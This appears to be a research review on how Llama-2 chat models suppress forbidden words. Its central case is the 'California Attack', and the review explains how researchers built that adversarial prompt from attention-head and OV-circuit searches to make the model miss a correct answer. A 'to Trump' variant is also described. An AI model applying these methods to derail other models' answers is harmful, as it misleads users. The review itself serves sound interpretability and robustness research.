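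The counts don't support a claim that strong. Components in the 70B model are larger, so 34 of them may hold a more complicated mechanism than 35 in the 7B model. Three models from one family are also too few to establish a trend. In the later paper's figures, the ban divides the odds by about 18,000 in the 13B model and about 6,000 in the 70B model, although the report's summary describes the total effect as the same in both.

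Accounts of the study give different counts for the 7B model. Wang and colleagues' workshop abstract gives 41, as does the course report, but their workshop slides and the later paper give 35.

One possible reason is that the course report describes adding up the components' separate scores. These sum to less than the effect of patching the components together, so it takes more components to reach a given total this way. A software error may also have contributed. Late in the project, the team discovered that the library they used had converted Llama-2 incorrectly, and they repeated the work with corrected code. The results were essentially the same, but so many components near the end of the list had weak effects that a small change in the scores could easily move the cut-off by a few components.

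### What the suppressor heads write

To find out whether the suppressor heads push the forbidden word down or merely stop supporting it, Wang and colleagues examined their OV circuits.

Their OV suppression score measures how a head's output would affect a word if the head attended to that same word. In outline, the calculation takes a vector x for the forbidden word, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix W, and compares the result with the forbidden word's own direction u in the unembedding matrix:

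effect on the word's own score ≈ (xW) · u

A negative value means that attending to the word makes the model less likely to output it, and a positive value means the opposite. The measure leaves out how much the head attends to the word, so the researchers measured that separately.

| | Top ten suppressor heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the forbidden word | 19.64% | 0.86% |
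| Average OV suppression score | −1.22 | 0.12 |

The top ten heads attend to the forbidden word about 23 times as much as the others do, and they suppress the word they attend to. Most other heads barely attend to it and, on average, would promote it slightly, as the copying heads in small transformers do.

These two properties explain the patching scores. In the competing prompt, such a head attends to "California" and writes a vector that makes "California" less likely. In the noncompeting prompt, it can attend to "Florida" and make that less likely instead. Moving its output from the first prompt to the second therefore makes the right answer less likely. At least as a group, the strongest heads actively suppress the right answer.

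The patching and OV scores aren't yet evidence that the heads respond to the ban, because the control prompt never mentions "California". A copy suppression head would get the same scores even if the system message said the assistant loves California.

The averages also hide large differences. Wang and colleagues stress in their slides that both attention and OV behaviour vary from head to head. According to the course report, certain heads attend more to some kinds of words, such as the names of countries, and the top suppressor head attends especially strongly to "California". A head like that may contribute much to the suppression on one fact and little on another.

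A head's position in the model affects how much of its effect the first-order score captures. Among the heads in the study, L31H27 is in the last of the 32 layers (numbering starts at zero). Only the final MLP can still process its output, so its score captures nearly all of its effect on the prediction. The score for L18H9 leaves out whatever the thirteen later layers do with its output. Even if two heads in these positions had equal scores, the model could therefore depend on one much more than the other.

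Their positions also limit what information they can use. By the last layer, the residual stream may already clearly favor "California", and a head can use that prediction as a signal, as L10H7 does near the end of GPT-2 Small. The prediction may be less developed at layer 18, so a rule that explains one of these heads may not explain the other.

### How the heads find the forbidden word

The suppressor heads' output is easier to describe than the reason they attend to the right position. A head's QK circuit compares positions by turning the vector at the current position into a query and the vector at each position the head can attend to into a key. Something about the key for "California", the query at the end of the prompt, or both must make them match.

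Several rules could produce this result. The query might contain the identity of the forbidden word, so that the head attends to tokens that match it. The head might attend to a particular position, since the template always puts the forbidden word at the end of the system message. Earlier layers might mark the word as forbidden by adding information to its vector. Or the query might contain the answer the model is about to give, so that the head attends to any earlier copy of that answer.

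Wang and colleagues ran tests of enrichment and specificity. Enrichment means that a vector gains useful information as it passes through the layers. According to the course report, earlier layers enrich both the keys and the queries in a way that leads the heads to attend to the forbidden word. This is evidence against a rule that relies only on the word's original embedding.

In the specificity tests, the researchers swapped the queries between competing and noncompeting runs, which didn't change the attention the key received. A query from a prompt that forbids "Florida" works just as well on the key for "California", so the query doesn't need to encode which word is forbidden. Changing the positional information in the key made no difference either, so the heads' attention doesn't seem to depend on the word's place in the prompt.

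Two of the possible rules remain. Swapping the queries cannot rule out a search for the model's own answer, because both prompts ask about the same fact. The query at the end of each prompt could contain "California", so swapping them would change nothing. A better test would use a query from a different question, such as one about the capital of France, and check whether attention to "California" falls.

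Some evidence supports a search of this kind. According to the course report, the suppressor heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is also the correct answer. The copy suppression rule would predict this, but it would be strange in a mechanism that simply looked for whatever the prompt forbids. However, the researchers later revised the paper because their early claim that the heads' keys favour correct answers over all others was, they said, partly mistaken. In their corrected account, some of the heads suppress anything they attend to, and certain words attract their attention even when they aren't forbidden.

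This also makes it unlikely that a mark left by earlier layers is the whole explanation. If the heads attended only to words marked as forbidden, they would not attend to an ordinary word elsewhere in the prompt, and the California Attack would not work on them. The mark could still be one of several influences, and their relative strength may vary between heads.

The researchers did not fully work out any head's attention rule, and they set aside the seven MLPs because there was little earlier work on decomposing them. They can therefore identify the components that make the forbidden word less likely and, for the strongest heads, describe what those heads write. But to find out which words in a new prompt will trigger the heads, they have to run the model or search for words that the heads attend to.

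## How does the California Attack work?

The California Attack makes suppressor heads suppress a correct answer that the prompt doesn't forbid. Wang and colleagues started with a prompt that forbids "floor" and asks Llama-2-7b-chat to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When they changed "an obedient assistant" in the system message to "an obedient assistant from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. The two extra words don't change the correct answer, and a human reader might take them as a hint.

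### Building the prompt

The researchers began with the heads that their patching scores had ranked as the strongest suppressors. For these heads, they searched for the tokens that would attract the most attention. In outline, the search computes

match(t) = q · k(t)

where q is the head's query at the end of the prompt and k(t) is the key it would compute from the embedding of token t. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives a ranking, so the researchers don't have to guess promising words and write a prompt for each.

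The ranking only supplies candidates, because a token whose embedding matches the query well may still attract little attention in an actual prompt. A head in layer 27 computes its keys from vectors that 27 earlier layers have already changed.

The search led to L27H29, a head that tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbids a different word. Prompts that ban "California" can't reveal this fault, because a reliable suppressor would also attend to "California" there. The choice of head also meant that the question's answer had to be "California". In addition, the model had to answer the question correctly without the attack's extra words.

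In his course report, Miles Wang explains that the forbidden word should be one to which the head pays little attention, such as "floor". A head's attention weights add up to one, so a forbidden word with a higher match score would draw attention away from "California". Suppose e raised to the power of the match score is 6 for "California", 1 for "floor" and 3 for all the other tokens together. "California" then gets 6/10, or 60%, of the attention. If the prompt instead forbids a word with a value of 11, "California" gets only 6/20, or 30%.

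Forbidding "floor" also makes the error unambiguous, because the model can say "California" without breaking any instruction.

The last step was to put "California" into the prompt in a natural sentence, by adding "from California" to the description of the assistant.

### The researchers' correction

Wang and colleagues' first account of how they found the attack also said that the heads' keys favour correct answers, a claim they later corrected. The course report still links the attack to such a preference.

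In a later forum reply, one of the researchers called the original explanation an error. The team had searched exhaustively for the embeddings that the heads would attend to most and used the results to build the attack.

If the heads favoured correct answers in general, the same trick should work for almost any fact. For example, an assistant "from France" should have trouble saying which country the Eiffel Tower is in. On the corrected account, the attack needs a word that particular heads happen to favour, such as "California", so we can infer little from its success about how many other answers are vulnerable.

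The correction also weakens the attack as evidence for a general theory of the heads, because a search through the whole vocabulary is likely to find some word that a head attends to for no good reason. But the search ranked words by attention and didn't look for prompts that the model gets wrong, so the wrong answer was still predicted from the heads' attention to "California".

### From the wrong word to the wrong answer

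At the end of the attacked prompt, L27H29's query matches the key for "California" in the system message, so the head attends to that word. Its OV circuit then writes a vector that lowers the word's score. This would help the model obey a ban on "California", but here "California" is the correct answer. Other components also lower its score, and together they lower it enough that "California" is no longer the model's top prediction.

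The attack achieves with ordinary text the kind of effect that Campregher and colleagues produced in GPT-2 Small by multiplying attention weights.

"San Francisco" can win without any component promoting it. As in the three-word example, the probability that "California" loses goes to the other words, so the runner-up can become the most likely answer. This explanation is the researchers' best guess, and "San Francisco" was the second most likely answer when they ran the model themselves. San Francisco isn't a state, but lowering one state's score doesn't make the model choose another state.

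The guess doesn't explain every result. Wang and colleagues show "San Francisco" as the output on their workshop slides, but a copy of the model on a hosting service answered "Bay" to the same attack. That copy answered "San Francisco" when the prompt banned "cat" instead of "floor", so the choice of an irrelevant forbidden word can affect which wrong answer the model gives. The researchers couldn't make their own copy match the hosted one, and suspected that the two systems put the prompt together slightly differently.

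### Repeating a word usually makes it more likely

The attack is surprising because a language model is usually more likely to output a word that has appeared in its prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave models a question with and without extra text in front of it and compared the next-token scores. The word they tracked from the extra text became more likely whether that text was a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". Such words typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the extra text could make them 10 to 100 times as likely.

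The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 without chat training. For probabilities this small, a 10- to 100-fold rise adds about 1 to 2 to the base-10 log-odds. The California Attack lowers the log-odds of "California" by about 2.08.

In the California Attack, extra words in the prompt name the right answer, and the model becomes less likely to give it. This differs from one of Niu and colleagues' examples, where putting "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" distracts Llama-3.1-8B by promoting a wrong answer.

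Induction heads promote a word when the text that preceded it appears again. The attacked prompt contains no such repetition, because "California" follows "from" in the system message, while the model has to predict the word after "in the state of". Entrainment, however, needs only an earlier appearance of the word, so it should still favour "California".

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports the same effect with whole sentences in 26 models, including all three sizes of Llama-2. If "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", the model becomes more likely to answer with that sentence. False statements, such as "Tokyo is part of France", also become more likely when the prompt contains them.

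These results make the attack surprising, but they don't directly predict its effect on "California". Both studies measured the effect of repeating wrong answers. The single words that Niu and colleagues tracked usually started with very low probabilities, whereas "California" starts at 96.3%. Their prompts also didn't forbid any words, and the instruction not to say "floor" may make suppressor heads more active than they are on an ordinary question.

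Entrainment, like suppression, depends on a small share of a model's attention heads. Niu and colleagues found that share to be 3% to 10%, and Liu and Chu found it to be 2% to 4%. In both studies, switching these heads off greatly weakened the effect of the earlier text. The 28 suppressor heads in Llama-2-7b-chat make up 2.7% of its heads. One small group of heads may therefore raise the probability of a repeated word while another lowers it, with the result depending on which group has the larger effect. The comparison is only suggestive because Liu and Chu identified entrainment heads in other models.

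### How much of the fall the suspected components explain

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by patching suspected components in the attacked run to undo the extra words' effect on them. Patching the top suppressor head raised the probability of "California" from 17.7% to 37.3%. Patching the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also patching four MLPs raised it to 94.3%.

Log-odds give a fairer measure of how much each repair achieves. The fall to be explained is

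without the extra words: log₁₀(0.963 / 0.037) = 1.415

with the extra words: log₁₀(0.177 / 0.823) = −0.667

fall: 1.415 − (−0.667) = 2.08

The two words divide the odds of "California" by about 121. Forbidding the right answer lowers its base-10 log-odds by 3.055 on average in the paper's dataset, so on this log scale, mentioning "California" has about two-thirds of the effect of an average ban.

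With the top head patched, the log-odds are log₁₀(0.373 / 0.627) = −0.226. Patching this head therefore recovers 0.44 of the 2.08 difference in log-odds, or 21%. The same calculation gives the other shares.

| Condition | Probability of "California" | Log-odds (base 10) | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.3% | 1.42 | – |
| "from California" added | 17.7% | −0.67 | 0% |
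| Top suppressor head patched | 37.3% | −0.23 | 21% |
| Top three heads patched | 59.9% | 0.17 | 40% |
| Top three heads and four MLPs patched | 94.3% | 1.22 | 91% |

The last repair restores about 97% of the lost probability, but only 91% of the fall in log-odds.

The seven components together account for most of the damage, which is good evidence that the researchers found the right area of the model. One head attending to the wrong word explains only a small part of the damage. The top head recovers 0.44, the next two heads add 0.40, and the four MLPs add 1.04, which is half of the total damage.

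Some of the MLPs' share may come indirectly from the heads. A later MLP takes a head's output as part of its input, so it may push "California" down further because the head has already done so. If a patch changes only the final sum, this effect remains until the researcher patches the MLP too. The MLPs may also respond to the word "California" in ways that don't depend on these heads. The repair figures fit both explanations. Each share also depends on the order of patching, because softmax and normalisation are non-linear.

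The attack needs several components. Another answer can overtake "California" only if the probability of "California" falls below 50%, which requires its log-odds to fall by more than 1.415. If the heads' effects are about the same size when measured from the original prompt, the top head's effect of 0.44 would be far too small, and so would the top three heads' combined effect of 0.84.

Removing one head can still be enough to restore the answer, because the attack succeeds by a limited margin. The course report found that ablating only the top suppressor head made "California" the top answer again. It doesn't give the head's number, but describes it as especially attentive to "California", which fits L27H29. The ablation result agrees with the patching result as long as no other answer has a probability above 37.3% after the repair.

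The attack also depends on the model's initial confidence. If "California" had started at a probability of 99.9%, the same fall in log-odds would have lowered it only to 89%, and the model would still have answered correctly. An attacker therefore needs a question that the model answers correctly but without very high confidence.

### Other prompts and the 13B model

The name originally covered more than one prompt. Wang and colleagues referred to "California Attacks" in their workshop abstract and designed several for the 7B and 13B models, though they called these attacks finicky.

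Miles Wang found one of these attacks by examining the heads' OV circuits. According to the course report, multiplying the vectors for the whole vocabulary by a head's OV matrix shows which words the head would lower most and least. Wang looked through the words that the suppressor heads lower most, and then, in the system message, described the assistant as an assistant "to Trump". This changed the top answer for the 45th president of the United States from "Trump" to "Great".

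The search for the California Attack started with which words the heads attend to, whereas this one started with which words they suppress. An attack of this kind needs a head that both attends to a word and suppresses it, because a head that would strongly suppress "Trump" has no effect on that word if it never attends to it.

"Great" is harder to explain as a runner-up than "San Francisco", because it isn't a name. The words "to Trump" may have raised the scores of words associated with him, in addition to lowering the score of his name. If so, the attack combines suppression with something closer to ordinary distraction.

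Adding "from California" also worked on Llama-2-13b-chat, which answered the bridge question with "Sure thing!" at a probability of 47.52%. The accounts differ slightly on the prompt. The course report says the prompt forbade "table", while the later paper says the attack was exactly the one that worked on the 7B model. The difference could matter because changing the forbidden word from "floor" to "cat" changed the hosted 7B model's answer.

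"Sure thing!" doesn't name a place, and it breaks the instruction to reply with a single word. "California" may have lost enough probability for a stock chatbot opening to overtake it, or the extra words may have disrupted the model's handling of the whole task. The repair figures come from the 7B model, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The researchers found no similar attack for the 70B model.

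## Do larger and newer models show the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues found no California Attack for Llama-2-70b-chat or for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. They suggested that bigger models may use cleaner circuits to suppress words, with heads that are harder to exploit. But they said they hadn't made a concerted effort to find an attack on the 70B model.

Limited searching could by itself explain the result. The attack on the 7B model began with a search through the vocabulary for tokens that match a head's query, which requires access to the model's weights. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the researchers could only try prompts on them. Meta published the weights of the 70B model, but running it takes several high-end GPUs, and the researchers' software supported it poorly. They scored its components but didn't examine what its heads attend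 to.

Even a thorough search could find no successful attack on a larger model that has the same fault. The attack changes an answer only if the model's confidence in it is low enough, so a larger, more confident model could still output "California". To find out whether the fault is absent or just hidden, a researcher would have to measure the fall in log-odds even when the answer stays the same.

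No attack was found on three larger models, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe from this kind of attack. It worked on the 13B model as well as the smallest one. The 70B model's stronger response to bans doesn't protect it, because a stronger suppressor does more damage if it attends to the wrong word.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the California Attack on a newer model. Researchers have instead tested whether newer models obey bans and understand the word "not".

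### Weak suppression and misdirected suppression

A model can fail at suppression in two ways. In weak suppression, it lowers the forbidden word's score too little and says the word anyway. In misdirected suppression, it lowers the score of a word that the prompt didn't forbid, and may miss a question it could otherwise answer. The California Attack produces misdirected suppression.

A researcher can detect weak suppression by forbidding a word and counting how often the model says it. A model could pass this test every time and still suppress the wrong word. To detect that, the researcher has to forbid something irrelevant, mention the right answer elsewhere in the prompt, and check whether that answer becomes less likely.

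Fixing weak suppression could make misdirected suppression worse. If training doubled the output of every suppressor head, the model would follow more bans, but a head that mistakenly attended to "California" would also do twice the damage.

### How often newer models break a ban

Newer models obey many simple bans on words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using any of the related words on a list. Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 34.0% of the 194 cards when the prompt didn't list them. It followed the rules on 91.2% when the prompt listed them and also told it to avoid words from the same roots.

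OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 97.4% on Taboo when it could reason in writing before it answered, and 72.2% when it couldn't. With reasoning, its only violations were related forms of the forbidden words. Written reasoning may therefore help compensate for weak suppression when the model answers. Taboo is easier than the forbidden fact task in one respect, because a player can describe a word in many ways, whereas a question about the Golden Gate Bridge has one right answer.

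Rana tested word bans in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each had one natural completion, such as "Au" for the chemical symbol for gold. Rana measured how likely the model was to give that answer without a ban, then forbade it and sampled 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in all.

| Word's probability without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban | Expected if the ban divided the odds by ten |
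|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% | 1% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14.1% | 4% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21.4% | 9% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 21.9% | 19% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% | 47% |

Violations become more common as the banned word's starting probability rises, and the group with the highest starting probabilities accounts for about 70% of them. Some increase would occur even if the ban suppressed every word equally strongly, because a word that starts out more likely would remain more likely under the ban.

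The last column shows what would happen to a word in the middle of each range if the ban reduced the odds by the same factor for every prompt. Dividing the odds by ten roughly matches the top two groups but predicts too few violations in the others, and dividing by more would make that mismatch worse. The strength of the ban must therefore vary between prompts. Rana also found that individual prompts differ widely from the average trend.

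These results don't show that Qwen follows bans less well than Llama-2. An average ban in Wang and colleagues' dataset divides the odds by more than a thousand, but they had removed the facts on which a ban hardly worked.

### Where Qwen's failures appear inside the model

For the internal measurements, Rana sorted the prompts by the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. By this standard, 624 prompts were failures and 1,876 were successes.

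Failures and successes differ most clearly in layer 27, the last layer. Among words that started at 80% or more, the MLP (feed-forward layer) pushed towards the forbidden word by 2.8 logits more in failures than in successes (12.4 against 9.7). Attention pushed against the word by only 0.4 logits less (0.8 against 1.2).

The two groups had nearly identical contributions without the ban, so the gap must come from how the model responds to the ban. If the MLP promotes the word less when the model follows the ban, part of the ban's effect comes from weaker promotion rather than active suppression.

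The comparison is partly circular, as Rana acknowledges. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word ends up with a high probability, so some components must have favored the word more in failures. The figures show which components did so, but not why.

Rana then used activation patching to see where the ban takes effect. At the last position of the prompt, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from a run without the ban. The sample had 125 successes and 125 failures. The table shows the resulting change in the forbidden word's probability, in percentage points.

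| Layer patched | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 point either way | less than 1 point either way |
| 18–19 | up 1 to 3 | down 0 to 1 |
| 20–23 | up 1 to 6 | down 5 to 14 |
| 24–25 | up 2 to 7 | down 14 to 15 |
| 26–27 | up 24 to 38 | down 11 to 14 |

Patching the early layers has no effect because later layers can still read the ban from other positions. In successes, this happens surprisingly late. Erasing the ban's effect after layer 25 raises the word's probability by at most 7 points, so the last two layers must restore most of the suppression.

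Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching it reproduces the prediction from the run without the ban. The 38-point rise in successes is therefore less informative than it looks, since it is just the average amount by which the ban had lowered the word's probability.

In failures, the same patch lowers the word's probability, so in this sample the ban had on average made the forbidden word more likely. But the sample exaggerates how typical this is, because Rana took 50 prompts from each range of starting probabilities. The forbidden word started at 80% or more in only a fifth of the sampled failures, compared with 70% of all failures. A word that starts below 20% is unlikely to become the top answer unless the ban raises its probability, so including many of these failures means including many bans that backfired.

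Replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 10 points. Rana didn't patch individual heads, so the study can't show whether Qwen has a counterpart to L27H29, the head in Llama-2 that attends to "California" when the prompt forbids something else.

### Failure signatures need base rates

An instruction not to use a word has to name that word, and naming a word usually makes the model more likely to produce it. Rana calls failures caused this way priming, and tested for two signs of it: the forbidden word is more probable with the ban than without it, and the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The table shows how often each sign occurs when the model disobeys and when it obeys.

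| Signature | Failures | Successes | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% | +14.4 |
| More attention to the word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% | −3.0 |
| Either | 94.1% | 94.4% | −0.3 |

Attention to the forbidden word occurs in nine out of ten failures, but it can't explain why the model fails, because it is slightly more common in successes. A suppressor head also has to attend to the word it lowers.

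The probability signature distinguishes failures from successes, but not sharply. It appears in 170 failures and about 240 successes, so the model still obeyed about 59% of the time when a ban made the banned word more likely. Usually the word remained too unlikely to become the answer.

In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but the model still said it. In the remaining 32.9%, the probability fell by 10 points or less. These are all cases of weak suppression, including those in which the ban backfired, because what favored the forbidden word outweighed what pushed against it. Rana didn't test whether banning one word makes the model less likely to use another word correctly.

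### Corrections to Rana's first version

The first version of the study attributed 87.5% of failures to priming. It had relied on the attention signature without checking how often that signature appears in successes. Rana lists several other errors in that version:

- The measure of a word's starting probability counted overlapping spellings more than once, then capped the total at 1.
- The method for reading a prediction from each layer normalised the vector twice at the last layer.
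- The patching code reused stored values that earlier patches had already changed.
- The confidence intervals resampled individual answers instead of prompts, although the 16 answers to one prompt aren't independent evidence about prompts in general.
- The prompts lacked the chat template, the formatting that Qwen expects around a user's message. When the code ran prompts of different lengths together, it also failed to put the filler tokens on the left, where they wouldn't separate a prompt from its answer.
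- The paper described a minimum starting probability of 20%, but the code didn't apply it.

Rana reran all the experiments with corrected code, and some conclusions changed. In the first version, last-layer attention pushed harder against the forbidden word in failures than in successes, but in the corrected version it pushed less hard in failures. Rana had also switched from measuring contributions in probability to logits. The same push changes a mid-range probability far more than one near zero, so the old measure could make attention look stronger in failures just because the word was more likely there.

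The central pattern, that violations increase with the word's starting probability, still holds after the corrections. But the study covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Numerical rounding also adds a little noise. Running the same prompt in a different batch typically changes a probability by 0.003, though one prompt changed by 0.18.

### Promoting the alternatives

A model can also avoid a word by making other words more likely. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model might promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it might construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and other suitable answers.

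They tested six open models on 648 prompts, comparing the scores each model gave to one right and one wrong answer. The models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time when the prompt didn't contain "not", but only 45% to 58% of the time when it did, which is close to chance. Yoon and colleagues found a similar weakness with open-ended answers, where models repeated the negated answer in 37% to 71% of cases.

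Adding "not" still shifted the models' scores towards the answer that was now correct in at least 95% of cases. The shift was often too small to change the model's answer, as when Qwen makes a forbidden word less likely but still outputs it.

Attention heads in the middle and later layers help cause errors on negated prompts by promoting familiar associations, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a certain layer onwards to the first and current tokens, which raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so the improvement on new prompts may be smaller. The heads in the California Attack instead cause errors by suppressing a correct answer.

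The researchers examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to find out how the models handle "not" when they succeed. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the phrase it negates. Heads in the middle layers then carry a combined representation to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs promote answers that fit it. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy.

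The researchers translated the output of these middle layers into the words it would most promote or suppress. For "not gas", for example, the output promoted "solid". Another language model then judged whether the words were relevant. It found promoted words that fit the negated phrase in more than 80% of prompts, and suppressed words related to the original concept in more than 30%.

Those percentages measure how often each kind of evidence appears, not how much each mechanism contributes to the answer. The judge looked at the top ten words from each of nine layers and needed only one match. Still, the same test found evidence of construction far more often than evidence of suppression, which supports the researchers' conclusion that construction plays the larger role.

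If newer models also obey bans mainly by promoting alternatives, the California Attack would have less to exploit, because it relies on heads that suppress whatever they attend to. But these prompts use "not" to describe the answer, not to forbid the model from saying a word. In the forbidden fact task, every alternative to the forbidden word is false, so promoting alternatives may be less useful there. Even a secondary suppression mechanism could cause errors if it attended to the wrong word.

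### Forbidden concepts remain readable

People who are told not to think of a white bear often think of one. *Don't Think of the White Bear* tests nine language models for a similar rebound by measuring the probability of forbidden words under different kinds of distraction. Distractors based on meaning caused the strongest rebound, while repetition helped the models suppress the word. Like Rana's results, the rebound is evidence of weak suppression.

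Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to describe a scene, such as an arctic environment, and told it either to include a concept or not to mention it. Other prompts didn't mention the concept or banned an unrelated one. They then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate from the residual stream whether a concept was present.

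This design adds a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, a control that neither Rana nor Wang and colleagues had. At the positions of the concept's own words, the average probe score in layer 4 was 0.88 when the prompt banned the concept and 0.87 when it requested it. With the concept absent, the score was 0.07. In layer 32, the scores were 0.85 with a ban and 0.87 with a request.

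A prompt that says "white bear" leaves traces of the concept in the model even if it forbids mentioning it. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also tried bans that described the concept without naming it, and the probes still detected it much more strongly than when it was absent. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. But a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" is practically a definition, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the ban from that of bringing up the concept.

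At the last position, the layer 3 score was 0.67 with a ban and 0.37 with a request. Word order could explain the difference, because the example ban ends with "white bear" while the example request ends with "in the description". The results therefore don't show that a ban makes a concept more prominent than a request does.

The effect on the model's writing is less certain. When the prompt directly banned a word, none of the analysed outputs contained it, compared with 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention the concept. But the researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban, and only 375 of the 408 expected outputs remain in this group. If all 33 missing outputs contained the forbidden word, the true rate would be 8%, only slightly lower than without a ban.

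Outputs written under a ban on a concept were slightly closer in meaning to it than outputs written with the concept absent, by 0.012 on the researchers' similarity scale. But they were further from it, by nearly the same amount, than outputs written under an unrelated ban. This second comparison is unfair because the researchers removed outputs containing the concept's name from the direct-ban group but not from the unrelated-ban group, where 12.3% contained it. The data therefore don't show whether forbidden concepts influence what the model writes.

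The similarity between banning and requesting a concept matters more for the California Attack. A suppressor head has to distinguish a forbidden word from one that the prompt merely mentions, and if the two look alike inside the model, the head could easily suppress the wrong one. But the probes learned to detect the concept, not the ban, so the model may still mark forbidden words in a way the probes don't measure.

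Some heads in Llama-3.1-8B do respond differently to a ban. One head in layer 14 gave the concept's words 6.8 percentage points more of its attention when the prompt banned the concept than when it asked for it, though word order could have contributed to this difference too. Compared with an unrelated ban, the increase was 5.3 points, but that comparison used very few prompts. The head is a good candidate for a California-style search because Zhou and colleagues also found that attention around layer 14 of this model was important for negation. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured only where the head attends, so it could promote the forbidden concept, suppress it or do neither.

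## How can one test that an attack works for the reason claimed?

The usual account of the California Attack contains three claims that need separate evidence: the two extra words change the answer, they do so reliably, and they do so through the suppressor components. An attack can work on one question and fail on most others, or work on nearly all of them for a reason its designers did not consider.

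### What the published evidence covers

Wang and colleagues have shown that the words change the answer, since nothing else differs between the two prompts. The hosted copy of the model also stopped giving the right answer, although it output "Bay" where the researchers' local copy output "San Francisco". A test should therefore count a success whenever the right answer is no longer the model's top prediction, and record the replacement separately. It should also save the exact sequence of tokens the model received, which might explain such differences. The researchers did all their patching on the local copy, so we can only assume that the hosted copy failed through the same heads.

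There is little evidence that the attack is reliable. The researchers describe successes only on the bridge question, in two models, and on the "to Trump" question. They don't say how many other attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. One of the researchers has called the attack "finicky".

The evidence about components is better. Patching three heads and four MLPs recovers 91% of the fall in log-odds. The researchers call these the "top" components, which suggests they took them from their general ranking rather than choosing them to fit this one prompt.

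But the researchers don't name the heads they patched. Their ranking puts L18H9 first, but the head they describe as attending to "California" is L27H29. If "the top suppressor head" follows the ranking, no published result isolates L27H29. The course report describes the top head as especially attentive to "California", which could fit either head. The researchers also report no comparison with other components, so it is unknown how much of the answer would return after patching any three heads and four MLPs.

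### What a patch can show

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies a value from the working run into the broken one to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a value from the broken run into the working one to test whether the original value was necessary.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose two heads each lower "California" enough on their own to move it out of first place. Denoising one head at a time misses both, because the other head still keeps the answer wrong. Noising finds both, because inserting either head's attacked output into the original run makes the answer wrong. If the answer fails only when both heads act, denoising finds both heads and noising one at a time finds neither.

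Wang and colleagues report only denoising for the attack. The top head alone is probably too weak to spoil the original prompt, so the missing test is to noise all seven components at once.

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a yes-or-no measure can give all the credit to whichever contributor pushes the model over a threshold. For example, restoring the top head changes the top answer, yet that head accounts for only 21% of the fall.

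The MLPs raise a different problem because an MLP's output in the original run depends on everything that earlier layers computed. Moving that output into the attacked run brings much of this undamaged computation along, so four late MLPs chosen at random might also repair the answer quite well. Path patching could show how much of the MLPs' effect comes from the suppressor heads, because it changes only what one component passes to another.

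The choice of measure can also affect which heads a test finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, where two negative heads make the correct name less likely. In one test, changing a name in the sentence left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. A negative head could lower that by at most 0.03, and a search based on probability missed one of the two, L11H10. A search based on the difference between two logits found both.

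Log-odds have no such floor, but the log-odds of "California" also fall when the logit of "Sure" rises. The difference between the logits of "California" and "Nevada" stays the same in that case. A test should report both measures.

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between two prompts. The published patches compare "an obedient assistant from California" with "an obedient assistant", so they detect responses to a longer sentence, a place name or a new persona as well as to "California" itself. Comparing "from California" with "from Colorado" would come closer to isolating the response to "California". Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps of this kind, and found that it matters which word is swapped. In the indirect-object sentences, patching detected only one of the three name movers when they swapped the repeated name, but almost every method detected all three when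 they changed the other mentions instead.

### Sufficient components need not be the only ones

Even a complete repair would not prove that the seven components are *the* mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching identifies one set of components sufficient to change the behaviour, but other sets may also be sufficient. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

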